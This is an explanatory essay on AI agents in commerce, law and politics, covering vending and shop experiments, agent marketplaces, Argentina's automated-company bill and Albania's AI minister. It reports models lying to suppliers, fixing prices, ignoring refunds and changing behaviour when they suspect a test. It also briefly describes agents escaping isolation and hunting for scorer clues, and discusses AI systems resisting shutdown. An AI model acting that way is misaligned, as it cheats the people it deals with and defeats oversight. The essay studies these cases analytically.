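Models have since become much better at this work, at least in simulation. In the Vending-Bench 2 test, a model starts with $500 and runs a simulated vending machine for a year. Some suppliers cheat, deliveries fail and customers demand refunds. The score is the money left at the end. On the leaderboard in Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra averaged $15,515, 39 percent more than the earlier record of $11,182 by Claude Opus 5. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* cites Andon's estimate that a strong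 human strategy could earn $63,000, about four times as much as GPT-6 Astra.

A model's general ability doesn't reliably predict its score. Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026 as its strongest public model, came twelfth. *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese news report by 新智元, explains that the model suspected it was being tested and recalled details from the paper about the test. When a supplier closed, the model assumed this was a trap. It placed orders too small to earn wholesale prices and bargained weakly. Its score may therefore understate what it would earn in a business it believed to be real. The same suspicion could affect how honestly a model behaves in these tests.

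Honesty has varied considerably between models. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.8 deceived less than its predecessors and also made less money. The next model tested, Claude Fable 5, returned to the earlier tactics. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* reports that it lied to a supplier about a cheaper rival quote and planned to make a competitor depend on it for stock so that it could dictate the competitor's prices. In other simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* reports that Claude Opus 5 set its record while inventing supplier bids and ignoring complaints that should have led to refunds.

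Deceiving suppliers does not necessarily earn a model more money. In September, Andon Labs tested three models that all deceived suppliers, but their results were far apart (*Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench*, 2026). GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't paid for and averaged $14,428. Claude Opus 5.5 made up price histories, denied terms it had agreed to, and averaged $9,235, less than Opus 5.

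In the simulation, Fable 5's plan for its competitor was a bid for economic power. But Andon had told the model to make as much money as it could. The model chose an unpleasant way to pursue a goal it had been given, so the plan isn't evidence that the model would pass the second test.

### A shop and a café with human staff

In April 2026 Andon opened a shop in San Francisco, Andon Market, and put an AI agent named Luna in charge. The owners gave Luna $100,000, a three-year lease and the goal of making a profit, according to KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco*. Luna chose the stock, prices, opening hours and suppliers. It also advertised for staff, interviewed candidates by phone and picked two. Shopifreaks' *Andon Labs scales its AI-run vending machine experiment into autonomous AI-operated stores* (2026) notes that Andon formally employs them, but also describes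 Andon's AI-run businesses as having no human decision-makers.

*What happens when AI runs a store in San Francisco?* (The Star, 2026) describes a shop run by an AI called Luna, where visitors found too many candles, four copies of a book about mushrooms and no price tags. Luna had spent about $13,000 by late April, according to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, and the shop was still losing money in September. In August, Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna had forgotten the lateness policy it had written and had to be reminded of it first. Because Luna needed that reminder, it is hard to call the dismissal wholly its own decision.

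Andon's café in Stockholm opened the same month under Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, with a $21,000 budget. Mona arranged the electricity and internet, advertised for staff and obtained permits for outdoor tables, while people made and served the coffee. By mid-May the café had made $5,700 in sales and spent more than $16,000 of the budget, according to Landymore (2026), in *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*. Mona had ordered 3,000 rubber gloves for a handful of employees, and canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used. One of Andon's staff suspected that Mona forgot earlier orders once they no longer fit in the text the model could read at once.

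Business hasn't improved much. Tuutti (2026) reports in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit* that most days in November brought fewer than ten purchases. On many of those days, the model's computing cost at least as much as the café took in, before counting bread, rent and wages.

| | Controls money? | Chooses its own ends? | Bears its own losses? | Could continue without a sponsor? |
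|---|---|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | Up to €50,000 an order | No, the factory wants cheap parts | No, the factory does | No |
| Claudius, second phase | No, people checked purchases | No, Anthropic and Andon wanted a profitable shop | No | No, though it came closest to paying its way |
| Luna | Yes, from the owners' $100,000 | No, the owners want a profit | No, the owners do | No, the shop loses money |
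| Mona | Yes, from a $21,000 budget | No, Andon wants a profitable, friendly café | No, Andon does | No, takings often don't cover the computing |

A better model might change the last column soon. GPT-6 Astra makes a clear profit in simulation, and a shop that was steadily profitable could pay for its own computing. The middle two columns would stay the same however skilled the model became, because the owners would still set the goal, keep the profits and bear the losses.

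### Markets of AI buyers and sellers

A single shop provides little evidence about what happens when AI agents deal mostly with one another, so Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) built a simulated market at Microsoft, described in *Magentic Marketplace*. In the larger version, 100 AI agents shopped for customers and 300 others represented businesses, such as Mexican restaurants. If a customer wanted certain dishes and free parking, her agent searched, asked questions, received offers and paid. The people and the money were invented, and the researchers wrote every customer's wishes in advance, so the agents decided only how to satisfy them.

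The researchers scored each purchase by

U = V × F − P

where P is the price and V is what having the whole request met is worth to the customer, which they set at twice the average price of the dishes. F is 1 if the purchase meets the whole request and 0 otherwise. Suppose the dishes cost $15 on average, so that V is $30. A restaurant with parking that charges $13 gives her 30 − 13 = $17. One without parking that charges $11 gives her −$11, because she has paid for something that doesn't meet her needs.

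When the agents received the three best-matching businesses, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the highest possible total gain for customers. When they had to search for themselves, the commercial models still did better than a strategy of choosing the cheapest restaurant with the right dishes. Longer lists of search results led to worse outcomes. With 100 results instead of three, customers' total gain fell by 4.3 percent with GPT-4o, by 44 percent with GPT-5 on its lowest reasoning setting and by 65.4 percent with Claude Sonnet 4. Most models contacted only a few businesses, no matter how many they could see.

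They also tended to accept the first proposal that arrived, which gave speed of response a 10- to 30-fold advantage over quality. A supplier who can't answer messages until she finishes work at six would do badly in such a market, even if no agent had a rule against slow replies. The experiment shows how a small tendency shared by agents can decide which businesses survive, though Bansal and colleagues' models are more than a year old and current ones may take longer to compare offers.

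In December 2025, Anthropic ran Project Deal, a week-long market described by Baronchelli, in which Claude agents bought and sold real belongings for 69 employees without human intervention in the negotiations. In some runs, each person was randomly assigned either a stronger model, Opus 4.5, or a weaker one, Haiku 4.5. People with the stronger model sold for more and bought for less. In two simulated runs, the same broken folding bike sold for $65 with the stronger agent and $38 with the weaker one. People with the weaker agent rated their deals just as fair, because they never saw what the other agent would have obtained.

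### By design or by accident

*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025), written mostly by Google DeepMind researchers, uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. It classifies these economies by origin and permeability. An economy's origin is intentional if somebody designed it and emergent if it arose as people adopted AI agents. Its permeability is how much events inside it can affect the human economy, and vice versa.

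| | Mostly sealed off | Open to the human economy |
|---|---|---|
| Designed | Magentic Marketplace, with invented customers and money | Project Deal, with real belongings |
| Emergent | Possible if humans and AI agents found it hard to trade with each other | Forty pump makers each give an AI agent their bank details |

Tomašev and colleagues expect AI agents to join the existing economy by default, and they worry about contagion. Baronchelli recounts how two booksellers' pricing programs reacted to each other in April 2011 until a biology textbook was listed at more than $23 million. In the "flash crash" of May 2010, automated systems made actual trades rather than just listing prices, and US share prices plunged before largely recovering within about half an hour.

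One proposed safeguard is a separate currency for AI agents, with rules on exchanging it for ordinary money. Suppose two agents are trying to book the same holiday flat for their users. One could let the other have the flat in exchange for some of this currency, then spend it on something its own user cares about more. The agent would hold the currency on its user's behalf, so it would still be acting for a principal.

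An economy of AI agents completely sealed off from the human economy would be useless, because people could not use the goods and services traded in it. Partial sealing is possible but hard to arrange, because it depends on everyone's choices. If one of forty manufacturers confined its purchasing agent to an isolated marketplace while the others let theirs buy anywhere, it would miss good offers and the wider economy would be hardly any safer. Partial sealing would therefore require some coordination, perhaps through regulation.

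### How AI agents pay and show whom they serve

The technical groundwork for an open agent economy already exists. Anthropic's Model Context Protocol connects AI agents to tools, and Google's Agent2Agent lets agents exchange messages with each other. Google also worked with more than 60 organisations, including Mastercard and PayPal, to develop a payment protocol for agents. According to Bansal and colleagues, the protocol relies on cryptographically signed "Mandates".

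To sign a permission cryptographically, such as one to buy shaft seals for up to €50,000, the factory uses a secret key to compute a number, called the signature, from the permission's text. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the factory approved exactly this text, because changing even one character would make the check fail. A supplier or a bank can therefore trust the order without trusting the software that sent it.

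Such a system makes it easier for AI agents to spend money and ties each payment to whoever authorised it. It doesn't guarantee that the payment serves that person's purposes. A mandate that limited only the product and price would have allowed the two-year exclusivity clause.

Identity raises similar problems. Tomašev and colleagues propose verifiable credentials, digital certificates that others can check, so that agents can establish trust before they trade. A supplier could use a credential to confirm that "Marta Klein" buys for the pump factory, but not that the copy of the agent writing today knows what another copy promised on Monday.

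### Terms that nobody wrote

Using signed permissions assumes that every deal is made on someone's behalf. Baronchelli finds the same assumption in Thomas Hobbes, who in 1651 called a representative an "actor" and the person represented the "author". When an actor makes an agreement within his authority, the author is bound by it. This describes the purchasing agent well if we consider one deal at a time.

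When thousands of agents trade, they settle on going prices, standard terms and ideas of what counts as a serious offer, though no single agent chooses these. Baronchelli cites experiments by Calvano and colleagues in which simple learning programs came to charge prices above the competitive level, even though the programs did not communicate and no manager had agreed to fix prices. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer found the same with language models, and also found that harmless-looking changes to the instructions altered how far prices rose.

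Baronchelli asks who gets to set or challenge such terms. He thinks we are more likely to get a few large platforms than the single sovereign Hobbes proposed as a remedy for disorder. Each platform would govern its own agents strictly, but nobody could settle disputes between platforms. He would prefer to divide the powers among different institutions, as existing markets do. His test is whether a person harmed by the combined behaviour of many agents can reach someone with the authority to put it right.

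By that test, the supplier with the lathe is in trouble. If one factory drops her, she can complain to it, but if forty purchasing agents come to treat a one-hour reply as normal, each factory can truthfully say that it never set such a rule. A platform that hosted all forty agents could require them to wait a day before choosing, but she would first have to prove that the pattern existed.

### Whether bargaining skill becomes economic power

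Project Deal supports the view that skill at bargaining turns into economic power. A difference of $27 on a broken bicycle is small, but such differences would add up for a large firm that makes thousands of purchases a day. Tomašev and colleagues expect "high-frequency negotiation", in which agents bargain constantly and far faster than people can. People with better agents could then get slightly better deals on almost everything and spend the gains on still better agents.

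But the $27 went to the bicycle's owner. On the opposing view, which is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's point that power depends on more than capability, ownership, licences and access decide who benefits. Andon employs the worker Luna chooses. A purchasing agent, however capable, can't keep any of what it saves unless the factory lets it. The developer of the underlying model also controls access, and can raise the model's price or refuse to supply it. If every firm needs the best AI negotiator to compete, much of the gain from bargaining may go to the few companies that sell it.

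The trials favour this second view on who gets the money, but they don't show that principals keep all the influence, because a system can affect what others do without having money of its own. Fable 5 could have dictated a competitor's prices while using an account that belonged entirely to someone else. The purchasing agent fails the tests of economic independence, but it largely determines whether a small supplier stays in business.

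Ownership might also protect principals less if an AI system could hold money without a bank. Anyone with the secret key to a cryptocurrency account can spend from it, and software can store a key. The system would still need someone willing to sell it the computing power to run on, but the seller might not ask who was buying.

### What would show an AI system acting for itself

In its first report on the shop, Anthropic predicted that an AI system would be a "striking new actor in economic and political life" if it could ever make money and upgrade its own abilities without human help. Earning money alone wouldn't show that the system acted for itself. Suppose an owner told a trading program to maximise its balance, gave it an account that nobody else could access, and then died. The program might pay for its own computing for years, but it would still be carrying out the owner's instruction.

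A better experiment would give an agent money without saying what it was for. Andon could let a profitable shop agent keep a tenth of its earnings in a separate account and promise not to touch them. If the agent left the money alone, offered it back, or put it into the shop, that would suggest it had no economic purpose beyond the one it was given. If it consistently spent the money on something else, even when this reduced the shop's profit, that would be evidence of a goal of its own.

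The researchers would have to rule out simpler explanations. They could reword the instructions, rename the account and repeat the trial many times, since a model might buy computing time only because AI systems do so in stories. They could then change the setup so that extra computing time no longer kept the agent running, and tell the agent about the change. An agent that had been buying time to keep itself running should then stop, whereas one that was acting out a story might continue.

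The most informative step would be for Andon to stop paying for the model, the rent and the wages, so that the agent had to cover them or close. Mona would probably have to close within days. If an agent instead cut costs, found customers and kept pursuing the same goal that nobody had assigned it, it would be much harder to describe as somebody's tool.

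## AI systems as legal and political actors

Owning property, making contracts, suing people and holding public office are powers that exist only because the law grants them, much as a chess player can castle only because the rules of chess allow it. These powers don't depend on skill. A shop agent that earned enough to pay its own rent would still need somebody to sign the lease, and the purchasing agent can spend €38,000 on shaft seals but can't own any of them. A company can own a house even if it has never traded and consists of little more than an entry in a register.

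Legislators could make an AI system more powerful without changing its software. In 2026 Argentina's government proposed a law for companies run by software. Several American states, by contrast, had already denied AI any legal standing of its own.

### Legal personality and moral status

Legal personality is the status of being able to own property, make contracts, sue and be sued in one's own name. A being has moral status if the way others treat it matters for its own sake. Either status can exist without the other. Most people think dogs have moral status, but dogs can't own property. Enslaved people had full moral status while the law treated them as property. A company has legal personality, yet hardly anyone thinks that closing a company wrongs the company itself, as opposed to its staff or creditors.

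Legal personality can also include some rights without others. A baby can inherit a house but can't sell it, and a company can own a house but can't vote. Legal personality doesn't require agency in the philosophical sense either. A dormant company with no staff has no beliefs or goals under List's conditions for group agency, but it can still be a defendant.

People often confuse the two kinds of status. ECIJA's *Milei’s proposal for companies without human staff* (2026) quotes the lawyer Mauricio París, who argues that granting full legal personality to entities without consciousness, morality or the capacity to suffer would surrender the law to technology. Companies also lack all three, so by the same argument they should not have full legal personality either. The argument is stronger if it is about who makes the decisions, because a company's decisions normally come from people who have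 a conscience and can go to prison.

### What Argentina's bill would allow

Argentine law currently requires a company to have persons, either human beings or legal persons represented by human beings, as El Cronista explains. On 29 May 2026 President Javier Milei's government sent Congress a bill to replace the country's company law. The law firm Marval's *Draft Bill to Structurally Reform the General Companies Law* lists many changes unrelated to AI, such as letting a company do any lawful business if it states no purpose. Two new legal forms in the bill drew most of the attention.

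The bill *Ley General de Sociedades* (Poder Ejecutivo Nacional, 2026) defines an automated company as one that does its business through autonomous algorithms or AI agents and needs no human staff for its ordinary operation. A company of any ordinary type can qualify, but it must declare the automation in its statutes and include the word "Automatizada" in its name.

Suppose the pump factory sets up an automated company in Argentina to do its buying. The company, rather than the software, would have legal personality. It would own the seals, owe money to the suppliers and appear in court, while the purchasing agent ran its daily business. Under the bill, the company would pay from its own assets for damage its AI agents caused. The factory, as the company's only member, would normally lose no more than what it had agreed to put in.

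If the supplier with the lathe won €300,000 in damages and the company had only €40,000, she would be €260,000 short. To recover the rest, she would have to show that an administrator was at fault, or persuade a court to disregard the company's separate legal personality and make the factory pay. Courts could do that when someone used the company to break the law or frustrate other people's rights, even without proof of fraud, but the bill makes this an exception for judges to apply narrowly.

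Under the bill, the company's administrators must still be human beings or legal persons, and a legal person that takes the job must appoint one human being to do it. A chain of companies managing one another would therefore have to end with a human being. However, most of the bill's rules are defaults, and it expressly lets the members of a simplified company agree on different ones. Such a company could arguably leave its management to software, although the bill provides for a human being as its legal representative.

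The second form is the decentralised autonomous organisation, or DAO. Members typically hold digital tokens instead of paper shares, and the organisation's rules run as a program, often on a blockchain, a record that many computers keep jointly. The bill defines the "protocol" as this program and the rules of governance. The protocol has to be an essential part of how the organisation governs itself, so a company that only uses such technology to keep its books would not count as a DAO.

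| | Automated company | DAO |
|---|---|---|
| What software could do | Run the ordinary business | Run the business, take decisions and distribute profits under the protocol |
| Who must still be there | At least one member, and by default an administrator who is a human being or a firm with a named human being | A registered human representative, a promoter who sets it up, and members whose identities the system records |
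| What pays for harm | The company's assets | The DAO's assets, even when the protocol acted automatically |
| When a person pays | If an administrator is at fault | If the representative acts with intent, abuses his powers, or breaks the law, the statutes or his instructions |

Stanciuc (2026), in *Argentina's AI-run companies plan still can't do without humans*, points out that even the DAO, the more autonomous form, needs a human representative for any act that requires a person's signature, and a promoter with unlimited liability for its obligations at formation. The second safeguard is weaker than it sounds, because the bill requires only that the promoter be a "person", which could include a company. The bill also ends the promoter's liability to outsiders for those debts once the DAO has registered and taken them over. After that, a supplier harmed by the protocol could claim against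 the DAO's assets, but against the representative only if the representative had misbehaved.

The authorities would also find it harder to inspect a DAO's protocol than its account books. They could demand information, and a DAO subject to anti-money-laundering rules would have to appoint one of its representatives as compliance officer. But the authorities would need a court order to examine parts of the protocol that were trade secrets or intellectual property. If the reason for dropping a supplier lay in those parts, she would need a judge's help to learn it.

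### Milei's comparison and Harari's reply

In June, Milei and his minister for deregulation, Federico Sturzenegger, defended the plan in the *Financial Times*. *Milei y el proyecto para crear empresas dirigidas por IA* (Abel, 2026) quotes their comparison with the Dutch East India Company. They argued that its foundation in 1602 gave the world the limited liability company, and that the machine and the legal entity together made modern prosperity possible. They wanted new legal forms for AI too, and a commitment to leave AI unregulated.

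Limited liability helped strangers pool their money, because an investor could lose her stake without losing her home. But its link to the Industrial Revolution is looser than the comparison suggests. The Industrial Revolution began about a century and a half after 1602, not "some years" after, as Milei and Sturzenegger wrote. The Dutch East India Company is also a poor example for calming fears about power, because it shows how much of it a legal form can create, which is what worries the bill's critics. Its charter let it build forts, sign treaties and wage war in Asia, and Abel notes its part in slavery.

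The historian Yuval Noah Harari answered in the same newspaper on 8 June. According to PYMNTS's *Argentina Drafts Corporate Law That Requires No Human Boss*, he warned that legal status for corporations run by non-human agents would give those agents an all-purpose key. The metaphor fits because a company can open bank accounts, hire lawyers and buy other companies, and in the United States it can also spend money on election campaigns. An AI system that ran a company could do all of these things through the company, without a separate legal right to each, unless the people the law still required stopped it.

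An Argentine engineer, whom PYMNTS also quotes, called the combination of such companies with full deregulation "programmed impunity", in which people keep the gains and machines take the blame. *Milei y su plan de crear un "laboratorio de impunidad artificial"* (Pessarini, 2026) quotes Oscar Soria of The Common Initiative, a think tank, who called legal personality for an autonomous AI entity irresponsible, dangerous and perhaps the last idea humanity will have. The bill gives legal personality to a company and not to the AI inside it, but this difference matters less if the people around the company have stopped checking what the AI does.

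The government argued that the reform changes less than its critics fear. When a Senate committee took up the bill on 24 June, Sturzenegger argued that there was no reason to expect non-human companies to be less safe than others (Ybarra, 2026, *Sturzenegger fue al Senado y defendió la creación de sociedades no humanas*). The official who oversees company registration added that the reform would leave the rules on civil and criminal liability unchanged (Senado de la Nación, *El Senado inició el tratamiento sobre la Ley General de Sociedades*). But the same rules can give different results when software makes the decisions, because the bill makes administrators liable only if they acted with fault or intent. If an AI agent cheats a supplier, every person involved may have been reasonably careful, whereas cheating by a human buyer usually means that someone at the company did wrong.

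A practical argument for recognising DAOs is that it can limit their members' liability. PYMNTS reports that a federal court in California found that a DAO could count as a general partnership, in which members have no limited liability. A token holder could then owe money for something other members or the program did. *Con abogados y emprendedores, continuó el tratamiento sobre la Ley General de Sociedades*, from the Senado de la Nación, describes a second hearing in August, where the lawyer and technology entrepreneur Sebastián Heredia Querro argued that founders were leaving Argentina for places with friendlier laws. Ricardo Nissen, a company law specialist, told the same hearing that the bill was good only for limiting businesspeople's liability. Both may be right, since protecting investors from a DAO's debts leaves the people it harms with fewer people to claim from.

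On 20 August, El Día's *Reformar las reformas* (2026) reported that the government had decided to change the bill. Patricia Bullrich, who leads the governing bloc in the Senate, announced that a human being or a legal person would have to take responsibility for an automated company. She wanted the management body to include at least one legal person competent to control the automated systems. According to El Día, this would rule out a company with no human participation.

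The original text already required human or legal persons as administrators by default, so the change is smaller than some headlines implied. It would mainly stop members from agreeing to do without administrators, and would add a competence requirement. Whether it works depends on what "control" means. An administrator who approves 300 orders a day from one-line summaries meets the wording of the requirement without fulfilling its purpose. A rival bill in the lower house (Cámara de Diputados), the *Régimen de Modernización Societaria, Jurisdicción Ágil y Responsabilidad Humana (SIMOSO)*, also covers automated companies and DAOs but puts human responsibility in its title. According to Abel, the government's bill was still in committee on 2 October.

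### States that deny AI legal personality

Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to artificial intelligence, animals, "environmental elements" and inanimate objects. North Dakota excluded AI from its definition of a person in 2023. A 2024 Utah law stops public bodies from recognising legal personality in AI, bodies of water, plants, weather and astronomical objects, among other things. The lists suggest that legislators were as worried about personhood for nature as about personhood for AI. New Zealand had given the Whanganui River legal personality in 2017, and campaigners elsewhere wanted the same for other rivers and lakes.

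A bill introduced in Ohio in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient, forbid them to marry or own property, and keep them from serving as company directors or managers. It would also hold people, such as the systems' owners or users, responsible for harm the systems cause. A legislature can't settle by declaration whether a system has experiences. The bill's other provisions don't depend on the declaration, because a state can bar software from owning property whether or not the software feels anything.

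Laws like Idaho's may achieve less than they seem to. In *Of Bitcoins, Independently Wealthy Software, and the Zero-Member LLC* (2014), the law professor Shawn Bayern argued that existing American company law might already allow an entity that software runs. His method uses a limited liability company, or LLC, and needs no new statute:

1. A person sets up an LLC and becomes its only member.
2. She adopts an operating agreement under which the company must do whatever a certain program decides.
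3. She transfers the program and some money to the company.
4. She resigns as a member.

The company now has legal personality and no members, and the program's outputs determine what it does. The obvious obstacle is that a model law many states have used requires a company to dissolve after 90 days without members. Bayern noticed that the model law protects some rules from change, but not this one. If the operating agreement can cancel the rule, the company can continue indefinitely.

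The lawyer Matthew Scherer replied in 2018 that Bayern had misread the statutes and that courts should not accept an arrangement the statutes' drafters never meant to permit. A judge would probably react the same way to a creditor's claim against a company with no members. The law professor Lynn LoPucki thought the method could work and found this alarming. A program can't go to prison, so the threat of prison would not deter it from crime. He also doubted that the states would close the gap, because they compete for company registration fees.

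Idaho's law doesn't clearly block Bayern's method, because the legal person is the LLC, not the program. Ohio's proposed ban on AI managers would come closer to blocking it. Utah denies legal personality to AI, but a separate Utah law lets DAOs organise as entities with limited liability, so a program can help run a legal person. The Argentine bill is in one respect stricter than Bayern's reading of American law. It defines a company as formed by one or more persons, and it requires a DAO to keep track of who its members are.

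### Responsibility gaps

A responsibility gap arises when something causes harm but nobody can trace the harm to the conduct of any particular person. In his conversation with Franklin and Rachman, List says society can treat such harm like an avalanche, for which nobody is to blame, or find a way to close the gap. Society has often closed the gap for companies by making the company itself liable for compensation, even if no employee, manager or director is individually liable. Some countries have extended this from civil to criminal liability.

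Corporate liability already covers most AI systems, because a company owns or operates them. If the factory's purchasing agent cheats a supplier, the supplier can sue the factory. Making an AI system a legal person, so that it could pay damages itself, would help mainly if the system had no owner, or if the owner had taken every reasonable care and the law required fault. In the second case, legislators could instead make the owner pay regardless of fault, as many legal systems do with the keepers of dangerous animals. The factory would then have a reason to prevent even harm for which no court could have found it at fault.

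Some apparent gaps in responsibility also close when a closer look identifies a human decision that contributed to the outcome. Although nobody at the factory decided to drop suppliers who answered slowly, someone let the agent select suppliers without keeping a log of its reasons, and a court could ask whether that was careless.

California is taking a similar approach to the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. The state sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the *Los Angeles Times* reported. The suit treats what the agents did as the company's failure, so the claim does not depend on whether the 700 agents acted individually, as a group or not at all, or on whether OpenAI knew about the attack at the time.

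California's main difficulty will be showing that OpenAI could have foreseen the harm. OpenAI was running hacking exercises and meant to keep its agents isolated, so the state can argue that an escape was the danger it should have guarded against. The company could answer that nobody would have predicted a shared message board or a hunt for clues about the scorer. Courts often ask whether a defendant could have foreseen the general kind of harm, rather than every step that led to it, and that test would favour the state. If the court required the company to have foreseen more of the details, each new trick by an AI system would count as unforeseeable the first time, and responsibility gaps would be common.

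List also asks how anyone could punish an AI system. A court can strip a company of its assets, which matters because the people who own the company lose money and can replace the managers. A fine would deter the purchasing agent only if the money served one of the agent's goals and the agent changed its behaviour to avoid paying. Deleting the agent would accomplish little if the factory then started another copy. Retraining might prevent a repetition, but it would repair the agent rather than punish it.

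### The case for giving AI systems rights

In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2024), Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein argue for AI rights without relying on moral status. They consider future AI systems that are very capable and have goals people didn't intend. People would want to switch these systems off or change their goals, so the systems would have a reason to strike first. Both sides would do better under peace than under conflict, but neither could rely on the other to keep the peace, a situation game theorists call a prisoner's dilemma.

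Salib and Goldstein propose to change the incentives by giving AI systems rights to own property, make contracts and sue. A system that can trade gains something every year that peace lasts, and so do the people it trades with. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a system which can neither own nor trade gets 0.5 units of value a year from peace, and that each year counts for 5 percent less than the one before. Peace is then worth

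0.5 / (1 − 0.95) = 10

Suppose seizing what it wants is worth 15 to an AI system, after allowing for the chance of failure. If peace is worth less than that, the system does better by attacking. If rights to trade raise the yearly value of peace to 1, peace is worth 20, and the system does better by keeping its bargains. The same reasoning applies to people deciding whether to shut the system down.

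This explains why the proposal concerns contracts and property. A bare promise not to harm AI systems would give neither side much to lose by breaking the peace, whereas years of profitable trade would. But the argument holds only while attacking is worth less to the system than peace. If the system became so strong that an attack was worth 25, it would attack despite its rights. Owning property could make it that strong, since money buys computing power, allies and protection from being switched off. The system would also have to expect people to respect its rights for years, although a legislature could quickly repeal them.

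The argument also works only if the AI system wants something that trade can provide. Nobody has shown that the purchasing agent wants anything for itself, and Claudius, Luna and Mona all ran shops or a café for other people's profit. Giving such a system a bank account would mostly give another account to whoever writes its instructions, and would not make the system more cooperative. The argument is therefore weak for current systems. It is more persuasive as a plan for systems that have lasting goals of their own and that people can no longer easily control, but that are not yet strong enough to do without people.

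Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues take a more piecemeal approach in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025). They treat personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that societies confer for practical reasons, and argue that societies can grant some of these without the others. Under maritime law, for example, a creditor can sue a ship and have a court seize it, which helps if the owner is on another continent. This legal status doesn't give the ship a right to vote or imply that it deserves anything.

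| Part of the bundle | Problem it might solve | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Being sued, with a compulsory deposit or insurance | A supplier has something to claim against when she can't find an owner | The deposit is too small, and owners treat it as the limit of what they owe |
| Making contracts in its own name | A supplier knows which party owes her money | The factory disowns bad bargains and keeps good ones |
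| Owning property for its own use | A system with its own goals has a reason to keep the peace | It gains wealth and influence that no owner or voter controls |
| Voting or holding office | None that is obvious today | Whoever can copy the software can multiply its votes |

The first row is the easiest to defend, because it adds a source of compensation without taking anything away from anyone, as long as owners remain liable too. Article 14 of the bill from Argentina's Poder Ejecutivo Nacional similarly makes an automated company liable with its own assets, but it requires no minimum deposit or insurance. The last row shows that some rights fit software badly. If each of the factory's fifty copies of the purchasing agent had a vote, the factory could just as easily start fifty thousand copies to get more votes.

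The main objections to legal recognition of AI systems are that owners will use it to escape liability and that it will create power without accountability. Ordinary companies already raise the first problem, and lawmakers know several remedies, such as insurance and making owners pay when they abuse the company form. The second problem is harder because a powerful human director has a body, a reputation and a limited life, which give others some hold over her, while an AI system that owned property might have none of these. Separate rights are therefore easier to justify when they make a system easier to hold to account than when they let it accumulate resources.

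### Albania's AI minister

Public officials have power over people who never agreed to deal with them. In September 2025, Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that an AI system called Diella would join his new cabinet and be responsible for public procurement. He promised that it would make tenders free of corruption. Diella had begun that year as an assistant on the government's website, where it helped people obtain official documents.

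Diella is not legally a minister in the way human ministers are. Albania's constitution requires ministers to be eligible to stand for parliament, which excludes software, and the opposition called the appointment unconstitutional. The president's decree avoided the difficulty by making Rama responsible for setting up and running the virtual minister. Any legal authority that Diella's outputs have must therefore come from him or from another official with the power to sign. An avatar of Diella addressed parliament on screen on 18 September, but Diella had no right to sit there.

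Diella could still have real power. If officials signed whatever it recommended, its outputs would determine which firms won contracts, just as the purchasing agent's drafts determine the factory's orders when a manager approves them all. Rama said that tender decisions would pass to Diella step by step, but his statement doesn't show that it has decided any. To show that, the government would have to publish what Diella recommended for particular tenders, which official approved each recommendation, and how often officials overruled it.

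Those records would also help to show who was influencing Diella. People choose the criteria for a good bid, the documents the system reads and the model it runs on. A corrupt official who could no longer pick the winner might still favor a bidder by adjusting the weight given to delivery time, and the result would look impartial. In December 2025, anti-corruption prosecutors had the head of the state agency that developed Diella placed under house arrest in an investigation into rigged tenders. The investigation does not prove the agency head guilty or show that Diella itself did anything wrong. But replacing a procurement officer with software moves the opportunity for corruption to the people who buy, configure and maintain it.

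In October 2025 Rama also announced that Diella was "pregnant" with 83 assistants, one for each of his party's members of parliament, which would follow debates and suggest how to respond. These assistants would not need to hold office or have legal personality. If most of the members relied on the same system for their arguments, it could influence legislation more than a minister does, just as a chatbot that cannot vote can influence an election by persuading voters. Members would still cast their own votes and answer for them to their constituents, but constituents would have no way of knowing how much of a member's argument was her own.
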